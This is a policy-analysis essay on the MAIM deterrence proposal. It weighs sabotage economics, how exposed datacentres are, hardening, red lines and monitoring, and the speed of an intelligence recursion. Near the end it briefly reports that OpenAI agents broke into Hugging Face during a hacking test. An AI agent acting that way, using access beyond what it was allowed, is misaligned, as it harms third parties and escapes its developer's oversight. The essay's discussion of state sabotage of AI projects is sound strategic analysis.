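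If the rival can impose the punishment whether or not the sabotage works, the threshold falls to (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*), which is 11 at *p* = 0.9 and 55 at *p* = 0.5. RAND's model includes the same idea, as penalties that would outlast the arrival of AGI. However, a state with a decisive strategic advantage could presumably ignore most penalties.

*W* also depends on how much a government values the prize, and a cautious one might value a risky bid for dominance well below 100. Delaney suggests that a rival could lower the value further by planting malicious code in a training run, or just claiming to have, because the developer might then hesitate to trust its system with military tasks. If such doubts reduced *W* to 40, the punishment needed to deter would fall to about 6 at *p* = 0.9 and 50 at *p* = 0.5.

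### The reply that MAIM need not stop the race

Hendrycks and Khoja answer Rehman and colleagues and Abecassis together. They argue that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a rival that pursues superintelligence at all costs. Even if nobody carried out the threat, the rival would have to spend heavily to harden its projects and would have less left for research. If other states threatened the riskiest methods in particular, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival would have a reason to choose safer ones. If it hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, other governments would have clear evidence of hostile intent and could justify stronger measures.

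The cost of hardening can be added to the example as *H*, which the racing state pays whether or not sabotage succeeds. Racing is then unattractive if

*E* > [(1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*) − *H*] / *p*

With *H* = 5 and *p* = 0.9, the punishment needed falls from about 12 to about 7. At *p* = 0.5, it falls only from 110 to 100. Hardening costs therefore make a noticeable proportional difference only when sabotage is already reliable.

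Even this overstates their effect, because a racing state hardens its projects to make sabotage less likely to succeed. Suppose that spending 5 reduces *p* from 0.9 to 0.7. The punishment needed to deter the state then rises from about 12 to 40. If the state expects no extra punishment, the spending is worthwhile once it cuts the chance of successful sabotage by more than about 4.5 percentage points. A state that expected less protection than that could leave its projects as they were, so the option to harden can never make racing less attractive. Hardening costs add to deterrence only when an unprotected project would be hopeless.

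The threat of sabotage could slow a state's AI development without deterring it from racing. Delaney notes that even a successful American effort to defend AI projects against sabotage would take so much time, work and money that China might catch up. That delay would reduce the danger of sole control.

The argument about safer methods answers Rehman and colleagues better than the argument about hardening does, though Hendrycks and Khoja do not develop it as a reply. The equal-cost objection assumes that a state must give up its whole AI programme to avoid sabotage, but the original proposal would deter only destabilizing projects. A state that gave up fully autonomous AI research would keep its datacentres, commercial products and AI-assisted research. A state would lose all of these only if it raced and suffered a serious attack.

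Let *C* be the cost of giving up only the forbidden methods. The state that complies now gets −*C* instead of −*L*, and racing is unattractive if

*E* > [(1 − *p*)*W* + *C*] / *p* − *L*

With *C* = 2, the punishment needed changes as follows:

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Stopping costs the whole programme | The same, with hardening cost of 5 | Stopping costs only the forbidden methods |
|---|---|---|---|
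| 0.9 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 37 | 30 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 100 | 94 |

When a state is asked to give up less, sabotage can deter it without any extra punishment, provided that sabotage succeeds more than about 93% of the time. Rehman and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on how much a state has to give up. But if sabotage works only half the time, a narrower demand barely helps, because an even chance of the prize still attracts the state.

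A low *C* also depends on conditions that states may not be able to meet. They would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary development, and the complying state would need some confidence that its rival was not continuing in secret, since the loss from being left behind could far exceed 2. Delaney is hopeful about the second condition because a China that feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown, and a mutual slowdown is much less harmful than a unilateral halt. American leaders might also avoid appearing to surrender by presenting the slowdown as their own decision about safety. Delaney adds that hawks could still prevail, and that Washington might dismiss the threat as a bluff because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

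Such a narrow demand would partly address the objection from Rehman and colleagues. The rest of the reply lowers the standard of success. The original paper described a situation in which no power "dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". In Hendrycks and Khoja's hypothetical case, a rival attempts it, and other states make the attempt slower, more expensive and perhaps safer. That may be worth doing, but it is a different policy, and the months of delay have to justify the danger of repeatedly attacking a nuclear-armed state.

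In Schelling's terms, escalating sabotage against a state that is already racing is compellence rather than deterrence. Lonergan explains that deterrence aims to prevent an action and has failed once force is in use, while compellence aims to change behaviour that has already begun and can involve limited force. She notes that this division reflects Western thinking, and that Russian strategists treat deterrence as a continuum that extends into conflict. But under either definition, sabotage that begins after the threat has failed is not evidence that the threat works.

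Hendrycks and Khoja return to the higher standard at the end of their argument. They do not believe a state that expected the response they describe would in practice pursue dominance at all costs, and they conclude that MAIM does deter destabilizing projects. Rehman and colleagues and Abecassis dispute this, and Hendrycks and Khoja offer little new evidence for it beyond the costs of hardening.

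Iran, which the critics use as a parallel, is a mixed precedent. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, a higher level than before. Iran had accepted strict limits in 2015, but sabotage alone did not bring that about. It had also faced years of economic sanctions, and other governments offered to lift many of them in return. Iran was also much weaker than the states trying to stop it, so its case may be a poor guide to how the United States or China would respond.

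Hardening is also weaker evidence of a bid for dominance than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. A company may protect its models from thieves, and a government may protect datacentres because its economy relies on them. If a state made its AI sector more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend, its rivals could misread this defensive policy and conclude that the state was preparing such a bid.

The worked example treats the saboteur's behaviour as given, but each state in a race has to decide both how to develop AI and whether to interfere with the other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the choices of the United States and China together. He starts with one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other even though both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation brings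 the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The incentives to compete grow when he adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation through support for nonproliferation could become possible only when he includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI.

Root's results depend on the payoffs he assigns, so they do not predict what either government will do. They are compatible with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states will sabotage one another by default. But in Root's opening game, sabotage results from the rivalry and does nothing to restrain it, much as in the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes.

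## Whether mutual vulnerability exists by default

The worked example took the chance of successful sabotage as given. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's claim that MAIM already exists implies that this chance is high. The defender who replied under Wildeford and Delaney's article distinguished this descriptive claim from the normative claim that states should maintain MAIM.

Neither claim implies that a rival would back down. The normative claim could be right even if the descriptive one were wrong, but following it would then require much more. If AI projects became less exposed, states that valued stability might, in the defender's view, have to deliberately keep their chips in a few places, disclose how many they have and what they use them for, and leave them unprotected. One state could impose some of this alone, for instance by threatening a rival's large underground datacentre, but the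 rest would need both sides to agree.

Mutual assured destruction also took some work to maintain, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows. But stopping a large missile attack was extremely hard with or without a treaty. Spreading computers across more buildings is much easier, so a vulnerability that exists today may not last without an agreement.

### The size and number of the targets

Hendrycks and Khoja give four reasons to think that states can disrupt frontier AI projects. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. And a developer that tried to fix these weaknesses soon would lose time and effort it needs for the race.

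The evidence on the size of AI data centers has grown stronger since *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* was published. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the largest site in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego draws about 800 on average. Microsoft plans a site of about 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin for 2028. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. An intelligence service can presumably do at least as well.

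The evidence on the number of sites points the other way. Epoch AI's research page *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The rest was elsewhere, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. In September 2024 the largest site in the world had computing power equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. By late May 2026, about twenty sites had at least that much, according to Epoch AI's site-by-site figures.

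Individual companies have also spread their computing across several sites. According to the same figures, OpenAI was using five large working sites in late May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. The largest, at Abilene in Texas, held about 510,000. Destroying it completely would have left about 70% of the total. This estimate is rough because Microsoft shares some of those sites and Epoch AI does not track everything, but it shows how far the target has changed since 2025, when the defender could still cite "few frontier datacenters" as a reason not to worry about an attack's reliability.

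The United States and China are also not equally vulnerable. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. American sites are therefore more numerous, larger and easier to see than Chinese ones, but China would have to strike them from another continent. Delaney notes that China seems to have no long-range missile that the United States would recognise in flight as non-nuclear, so a conventional strike on the American mainland could look like the start of a nuclear war. That leaves China mainly with cyberattacks and covert damage.

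### How long a project would stay broken

The claim about ability is trivially true in one sense, because a nuclear power that can destroy a country can destroy its datacentres. But MAIM requires a method that works reliably and stays far short of war, and the critics doubt that one exists.

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis goes through the main classes of attack. The mildest is interference with a model's training. Developers measure performance closely during training, so they would probably notice the damage long before the end and could go back to the last good saved copy. They would lose the work done since that copy, plus the time needed to find and remove the cause. Abecassis grants that they might not notice at once. Damage that left the measured performance unchanged could do more harm, but then the developers would not know that anyone had warned them.

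Abecassis next considers cyberattacks that destroy hardware, using Stuxnet as his example. That attack succeeded, but it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He argues that AI hardware would be a harder target because it varies in type and belongs to different organisations, and because an operator who saw the damage spreading could switch off the power. Epoch AI's figures support the point about ownership, since Anthropic uses sites that belong to Amazon, SpaceX and the cloud company Fluidstack. Abecassis thinks it would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles and drones.

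Most cyberattacks on infrastructure have had brief effects. The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 left customers without electricity for a few hours, and the ransomware attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 stopped its fuel deliveries for less than a week. Defenders study each method after it is used and close the gap, so a second attempt is harder. Stuxnet lasted longer because the Iranians did not know for months what was breaking their machines. American officials estimated that the wider sabotage campaign set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years, though other experts thought the delay was much shorter.

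Yet a saboteur may not need to stop a project for good. The danger Hendrycks and Khoja describe is sole control, so a delay is useful if it lasts about as long as the target's lead. If China is six months behind, a six-month American delay would close the gap, while a two-week delay would hardly change it. By this standard, Stuxnet would have succeeded and most other cyberattacks would have failed.

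This works only if the sabotage is one-sided. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other, and both slowed down. If each side falls to half its former speed, the leader is still ahead by the same amount of research, but the follower needs twelve months to cover what used to take six. Mutual sabotage can therefore lengthen the lead in time without changing the gap in capability. Abecassis says he has not yet seen an exercise in which even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or physical strikes halted AI development, though such results depend partly on the players' assumptions about what sabotage can do.

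Blocking the supply of chips would leave existing datacentres alone but stop them from growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a company's total computing power grew at that rate, a year without new chips would leave it with about 30% of what it had planned. That is a much larger loss than a cyberattack is likely to cause. But factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and a state that cut them off would hurt nearly every economy, including its own. China might bear this better than the United States, since American export controls already deny it the best chips and Huawei makes its own. Even so, a blockade of Taiwan would be a major international crisis, far from the limited sabotage that MAIM requires.

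In Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions, too, the stronger actions are more dangerous. The list runs from cyberattacks and deniable damage to datacentres, through killing researchers and conventional missile strikes, to using nuclear weapons. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. He also thinks nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse damages power grids and electronics, could set AI development back by years. On the present evidence, the milder methods would delay it by weeks or perhaps months, and those that would reliably delay it longer are hard to tell apart from war.

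### Hardening and dispersal

The ability to sabotage also depends on how the target responds. Full protection would probably be slow and expensive, but a developer needs only enough to make an attack's success uncertain. Ordinary commercial decisions, such as renting computing power from several suppliers, can provide some of that protection.

An even cheaper option is to threaten all-out retaliation against anyone who attacks an AI project. The defender calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar strategy in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its datacentres, and hide how far its work has progressed. They call this strategy risky, but it would reduce a rival's ability to use sabotage and require little new construction. Whether a state would believe such a threat is part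 of the larger question of escalation.

Dispersal may matter more in the long run. In distributed training, developers split a training run between sites that exchange partial results over a network. This is slower and more awkward than training at one site, but no single attack would end the run. An intelligence recursion might be easier to disperse than a training run, because thousands of copies of a finished model can work on separate problems in separate buildings while exchanging little data. The copies would still need a lot of computing power for their experiments.

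Falling training costs also make projects easier to hide. A reader who commented on Delaney's review assumed that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold every year. That is a 243-fold drop over five years, so a model that costs a billion dollars to train today would cost about four million. A government could hide a project of that size. The reader expects this to make sabotage impractical eventually, because nobody can attack a site they haven't found. The estimate assumes that the trend continues and that a model that costs a billion dollars to train today would be good enough to start a recursion. If a recursion always needs the largest models of its time, cheaper training makes hiding a project much less easy, because the leading projects keep growing.

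Of the conditions that leave AI projects vulnerable, weak laboratory security is the one governments and companies have most reason to fix. Delaney expects that American projects will probably not be secure enough to keep China from following their technical progress. RAND researchers grade the security of model weights on five levels, the highest of which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue level 5, so that rivals can see more and can choose a cyberattack over a missile.

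Few security specialists would give that advice. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, recommends that the United States adopt a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of its AI systems, including commitments to respond with measures such as economic sanctions. It calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. American AI projects were therefore still exposed in mid-2026, partly because Washington had not yet organised their defence, but nobody had chosen vulnerability as a policy. The agenda also seeks to deter sabotage, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to deter AI developers.

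Wildeford and Delaney point out that better hacking by AI systems could shift this balance in either direction. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own code before anyone attacks. But attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed, and a datacentre depends on power and cooling equipment that its operators cannot update as quickly as software. Delaney's reader suggests that AI agents might eventually test a laboratory's entire codebase and do all of its staff's work, which would also leave no employees for a foreign service to recruit.

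The gap in capability between the rival states may matter more for MAIM than the general balance between attack and defence. The state with the strongest motive for sabotage is the one that has fallen behind, so its hacking systems would probably be weaker than the systems guarding its target. During a recursion, that disadvantage would grow every week. The lagging state would have its best chance of success early, before it could be sure that an attack was necessary.

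### Whether governments would notice and act

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that states would recognise the danger with enough confidence to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence officers need little reason to spy on a rival's AI development, or cyber commands to prepare attacks on its datacentres, because such work is their "mandate" even when the stakes are low. They add that many analysts in the American security establishment already know the argument about superintelligence, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert.

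This argument is more persuasive about preparing attacks than about launching them. In 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. There is no public evidence that the group has used that access to cause damage. An agency can prepare an attack on its own authority, but a political leader has to order one and take responsibility for the consequences.

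Leaders have often declined to attack a rival's weapons program. The United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but chose to negotiate. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. As its government had gambled, no state used force to stop it, although the United States was far stronger and the danger was familiar. A Chinese superintelligence might threaten the United States with permanent subordination, which a North Korean bomb did not. But North Korea relied mainly on conventional artillery within range of Seoul to deter an attack, while a state that sabotaged the United States or China would be attacking a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads or more.

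Such a record makes it easier for a racing government to doubt its rival's threats. It would be tempted to doubt them anyway, because believing them would mean giving up the prize.

Delaney thinks China would probably notice in time if the United States made a bid for a decisive lead, but only if progress falls within a certain range of speeds. If AI systems improved too quickly, China might have no time to react. If they improved too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead, and China would have no reason to attack. Progress over months to years would leave room for both an American lead and a Chinese response. He also reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that present methods can lead to superintelligence. Beijing might learn from spies exactly what an American laboratory was building but not what the finished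 system could do.

Two readers of Delaney's review disagree about whether China's leaders will worry enough to sabotage American AI. One puts the chance at about 90%. This reader expects AI systems that help with hacking or biological weapons to alarm Beijing well before a recursion begins, and thinks an ingrained wish for strategic parity would be motive enough even if the leaders didn't believe AI would give a decisive advantage. The same reader offers a counterexample to this view from the Soviet Union, where a politically favoured theory of genetics persisted for decades despite the evidence. The other reader imagines ageing party officials hearing from confident technology executives that China is only slightly behind, and thinks such leaders might track the danger without being sure enough to start a war.

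Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, we don't already see states threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects to stop progress. The public might not see successful covert sabotage, or no project may have looked dangerous enough yet. If the second explanation is right, MAIM is a forecast of how governments will behave, and the original paper was wrong to say that it describes how they behave now.

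Some governments may come to target datacentres for reasons other than preventing a superintelligence. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, argues that datacentres serving a rival's armed forces are becoming plausible targets, as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. It includes non-violent attacks, such as propaganda that feeds local anger about new datacentres and the power and water projects they need. Delaney similarly thinks that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Datacentres would then be as vulnerable as any other military asset in wartime, but this gives no assurance that a state would attack them in peacetime to prevent a superintelligence.

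### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's estimate of a 25% chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months comes from three premises, to which he gives rough personal probabilities:

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. Given that fear, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
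3. Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney justifies the multiplication by calling the premises "largely independent", but he also states each one as conditional on those before it. If the numbers are conditional, multiplying them is correct whether or not the premises are independent. If the numbers are unconditional, the premises do need to be independent, because three events with separate probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60% could all occur together as often as 60% of the time, or never.

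The premises seem to be linked. Delaney himself observes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. Chinese attacks would then be most common when the United States was likely to give way, so a 60% estimate of the chance that it would give way would be too low if it ignored this link.

A larger problem is that the 25% figure measures a stronger outcome than the conclusion as Delaney words it, since it also requires the United States to back down after China's attacks cause the delay. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the first two premises are enough for the conclusion. On Delaney's numbers, the chance of that delay is therefore at least 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or 42%, and somewhat higher if China might sabotage American projects without fearing disempowerment.

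Neither figure includes the outcome that supporters of MAIM would like best. Delaney notes that if Washington were sure that China would attack and that the United States would then back down, it might decide not to race at all. No attack would take place, so the second premise would be false even though deterrence had worked.

The more optimistic of the two readers reaches about 60% with the same method:

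| Premise | Delaney | The reader |
|---|---|---|
| China is afraid enough | 70% | 90% |
| China carries out sabotage | 60% | 95%, for the milder kinds |
| The United States backs down | 60% | 70% |
| Product | 25% | 60% |

Much of the difference comes from definitions. The reader asks only whether China would worry enough to interfere, and counts milder sabotage without requiring a six-month delay. The reader's estimate falls from 95% to about 20% for direct strikes. The reader also considers the premises highly correlated, since China would probably keep up cyberattacks only if it saw them working.

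The reader forecasts a few years of persistent, low-level sabotage that delays superintelligence by at most a few years, with no agreement to slow down. The sabotage would end when training needed few enough resources to hide, or when defences improved and China chose to speed up its own work instead of escalating.

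## Whether red lines can be drawn and watched

Delaney's reader forecasts persistent, low-level sabotage, partly because smooth progress would give neither side an obvious moment to escalate. That kind of sabotage needs no red line, since a state can keep it up whatever its rival is building. Deterrence does need one, because a government that wants to avoid an attack has to know what would provoke one, and the government making the threat has to be able to tell whether its rival has crossed that line.

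### No equivalent of a launched missile

AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, so Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would object if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. They and Abecassis call this problem "salami slicing", in which a state takes many small steps, none large enough to justify a response. A state could do this deliberately, as in Delaney's example of a government that enlarges its training runs a little at a time. But Abecassis points out that the help AI gives to AI researchers grows smoothly anyway. A developer with no intention of deceiving anyone would therefore look much the same.

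Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the original paper does name a usable line, the intelligence recursion. They reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term is too empty to shape anyone's expectations. They find a recursion more useful because it is an activity, which a state can choose to avoid.

Abecassis mainly objects that this line comes too late. In nuclear nonproliferation, "breakout" is the time a state needs to turn its permitted activities into a bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more, and inspectors could estimate it by measuring uranium and counting centrifuges. Abecassis expects breakout in AI to be extremely short, since a developer could switch the same system from writing ordinary software to designing its successor.

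He considers drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, and finds other problems. A model trained to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers wanted that, and they cannot reliably predict how good it will be. It may also improve after training, when they refine it or give it software for using tools and working in steps. An earlier line would therefore have to cover much of the ordinary frontier development that the original paper means to allow.

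AI researchers have met the same difficulty without considering MAIM. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Others worried that a line drawn too early could forbid useful work and one drawn too late would not help. A former company researcher was more favourable to fixed rules, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

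The sample is small and not random, since only 25 of the 182 invited researchers agreed to take part. But unlike the three later critiques of MAIM, these doubts do not draw on the RAND commentary.

### What a foreign government could see

Even a clear red line is of little use if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. In his AI Frontiers article, Arnold argues that governments are likely to track poor proxies for AI progress, notice breakthroughs too late, and struggle to watch so many places. He adds that spying could provoke the other side.

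Computing power, chips and datacentres are the easiest things to count. Arnold also wants governments to track new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more efficiently from data. His example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers had thought necessary. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The episode is good evidence that intelligence services can miss an algorithmic advance, but weaker evidence that they would miss a bid for dominance, because DeepSeek was catching up with American developers.

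A recursion could be harder to spot than a new model. From a satellite, a datacentre full of automated researchers would look like one that serves customers. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies kept these models internal, outsiders would lose the evidence they now get by using the products. A company might reveal a recursion by suddenly taking computing power away from paying customers. Two interviewees named a decision to keep models internal as a milestone, but a company could also make that decision for safety or cost reasons.

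Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, each spread out to some degree, and adds firms in allied countries, such as France's Mistral. He thinks monitoring is easier for China, because American laboratories are less secure and Chinese firms work closely with a government that watches its own citizens. Leading Chinese firms release many models openly, so Washington can learn about those models, but not about any the firms hold back. Arnold also objects that the AI-assisted inspections proposed in the original paper do not exist and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

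Spying creates suspicion because the same access lets a government measure a rival's progress or copy its work, and the rival cannot easily tell which the spies intend. Each side therefore has reason to hide what it is doing, and Arnold adds that it might spread false information to seem less advanced. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, but he considers it an open question whether Washington and Beijing would.

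Sometimes even the developer does not know what its AI has done. From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A spy reading its internal reports before then would not have learned this either.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

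Arnold distinguishes false positives, in which a state sees a threat where there is none, from false negatives, in which it misses a real bid for superintelligence and may be unable to recover. A false positive could occur if the United States mistook China's purchase of chips for a national cloud service as a rush to build superintelligence. Arnold expects fear of missing a real bid to push governments into false positives. Each side would also know that its rival felt this pressure, and might attack before the rival could.

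A simple calculation shows how strong the pressure could be. Let *q* be the probability that a suspicious project is a real bid for dominance, *D* the loss if it succeeds, and *K* the cost of attacking it, including any retaliation. If an attack is sure to work, a government that minimises its expected loss attacks when

*q* > *K* / *D*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominance by a rival would be ten times as costly as an attack. The government then attacks at any probability above 10%. Suppose also that one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid, and that its intelligence service flags nine in ten real bids but also one in ten harmless projects. The chance that a flagged project is a real bid is

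(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

The 32% probability is far above 10%, so the government attacks, and about two in three of its attacks hit harmless projects. If the service wrongly flagged only one harmless project in a hundred, the probability would rise to 83% and about one attack in six would be a mistake. If sabotage worked only half the time, the government would need a probability above 20%, so it would still attack at 32%.

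Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Arnold's concern applies to any race to superintelligence, because poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would drive states towards miscalculated escalation with or without MAIM. They are right about the source of the fear, since *q* and *D* do not depend on their proposals. But mild forms of sabotage, and norms that excuse them, would lower *K*, so a government could act on weaker evidence. Mistaken attacks might then be more frequent, though each would probably do less damage. The transparency measures they recommend would reduce false alarms, so much depends on whether states adopt them before the sabotage begins.

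### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on a different reply, that deterrence does not require a precise line fixed in advance. States can also influence a rival through deliberate ambiguity and continuing dialogue. If those fail, states can use early sabotage to signal that the rival has gone too far.

Ambiguity does help against salami slicing, because a state that doesn't know exactly where the line is may keep its distance instead of stopping just short of it. But strategic ambiguity often leaves the response uncertain while the trigger is fairly clear, as with Taiwan, where everyone would recognise an invasion. Delaney also points to the uncertainty over when a NATO country would shoot down a Russian jet, and argues that Russia would be bolder if it faced no risk at all. The border is clear in that case too, yet in September 2025 three Russian fighters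 spent about twelve minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing. Under MAIM, both the trigger and the response would be uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja's first example is American cyber deterrence. Generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. Nobody has said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid.

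The absence of blackouts is weak evidence that the threat works, because a foreign government would gain little from causing one in peacetime. Less severe hostile operations are routine. In 2020 investigators found that Russian hackers had entered the networks of several American government agencies through SolarWinds software. The vague line may have prevented a catastrophe, but it hasn't prevented gradual encroachment, which is the problem the critics raise about AI. A blackout would also be obvious, and Washington could judge afterwards whether it was bad enough to punish. A state that waited for equally clear proof of a rival's superintelligence might act too late.

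The example also raises a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review's version of the same American policy as a reason for China not to launch cyberattacks on American datacentres. If an ambiguous nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may also protect a datacentre's power supply, and so deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

Their other example comes from law. Legislators often use words such as "reasonable" without defining them, and people still adjust their behaviour. This works because a court can hear evidence from both sides after the event and give an enforceable ruling, and because earlier rulings tell people roughly what to expect. The United States and China have no such court for AI projects. The state that felt threatened would judge its own case, with no earlier rulings to guide either side.

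Hendrycks and Khoja add that tax law is one of the few areas without such vague terms, and that it is particularly fragile. But American tax law does contain them. A business may deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses and a "reasonable allowance" for salaries, and courts can disregard transactions that lack economic substance. Judges developed the economic substance doctrine because taxpayers were obeying precise rules while defeating their purpose. That history supports Hendrycks and Khoja's broader point better than their remark about tax law does, since it shows that a vague standard can catch conduct a precise rule would miss, although this one needed judges to apply it.

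Dialogue is therefore the most promising of their methods. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that red lines cannot be arbitrarily vague, and they expect detailed talks to make them clearer over time. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also preferred reporting requirements that could change with the technology, and one expected fixed thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

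Early sabotage is a poor substitute for talking when progress is gradual. A laboratory that is attacked may have released a model, enlarged its computing cluster and automated more of its research in the same month, and it would not know which of these had prompted the attack. If the attacker explained why, the sabotage would show only that the threat was serious. Delaney is more hopeful, because an escalation ladder leaves time to negotiate after the first attacks.

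### How fast a recursion would be

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Abecassis the view that a recursion could take "days to weeks", too fast for rivals to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, which "would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt". The body of Abecassis's essay doesn't give the "days to weeks" figure. He writes that other people find it plausible that a recursion could happen too quickly to identify and respond to, and he contrasts this with Hendrycks's estimate of months. His main objection is that "either way" a line at the recursion leaves little margin for error, which the reply about speed doesn't address.

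Arnold's article gives the shortest estimate in the four critiques, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a "fast takeoff" lasting "minutes, hours, or days". Bostrom used those words in 2014 to define a category, not to make a forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closer to the claim that Hendrycks and Khoja dispute. It says that a system that found fundamental algorithmic improvements could reach superintelligence within weeks. Delaney expects a takeoff over months to years. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts about nine months between AI systems that match the best human programmers and superintelligence.

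Hendrycks and Khoja's range therefore fits these longer forecasts, but it rests on little evidence, because nobody has observed a recursion. In 16 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, interviewees doubted on technical grounds that a recursion would cause explosive growth, and in 11 they mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Rendall and colleagues say that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so even a slow recursion might be hard to follow. Delaney's reader adds that the developer itself may not know how close it is to a recursion or how quickly superintelligence would follow.

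Whether months are enough also depends on how long governments take to act. In spring 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs from inside a reactor that Syria was secretly building, and it bombed the site that September, about five months later. If a government needed two months to notice a recursion and another five to decide what to do, it would be too late to stop one that lasted six months but would have more than a year to spare if the recursion lasted two years, and the estimate of "months to years" covers both cases.

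Governments can respond much faster when the evidence is clear. President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. He had warned Moscow in September against placing offensive missiles there, so officials did not need to argue about whether the photographs showed a breach. The precise warning did not deter the Soviet Union, but it probably made the response easier. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a precise line is only one tool of deterrence, but it may be the most important one when time is short.

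If a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to be a workable line, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, at the level of chip production or the concentration of computing power, and accepts that these would delay some of the benefits of AI. The two sides are closer here than their dispute over speed implies, though Hendrycks and Khoja treat the earlier lines as a fallback and Abecassis would start with them.

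### The proposed line in 2026

Events since the September reply allow a partial test. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. Anthropic had already said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities.

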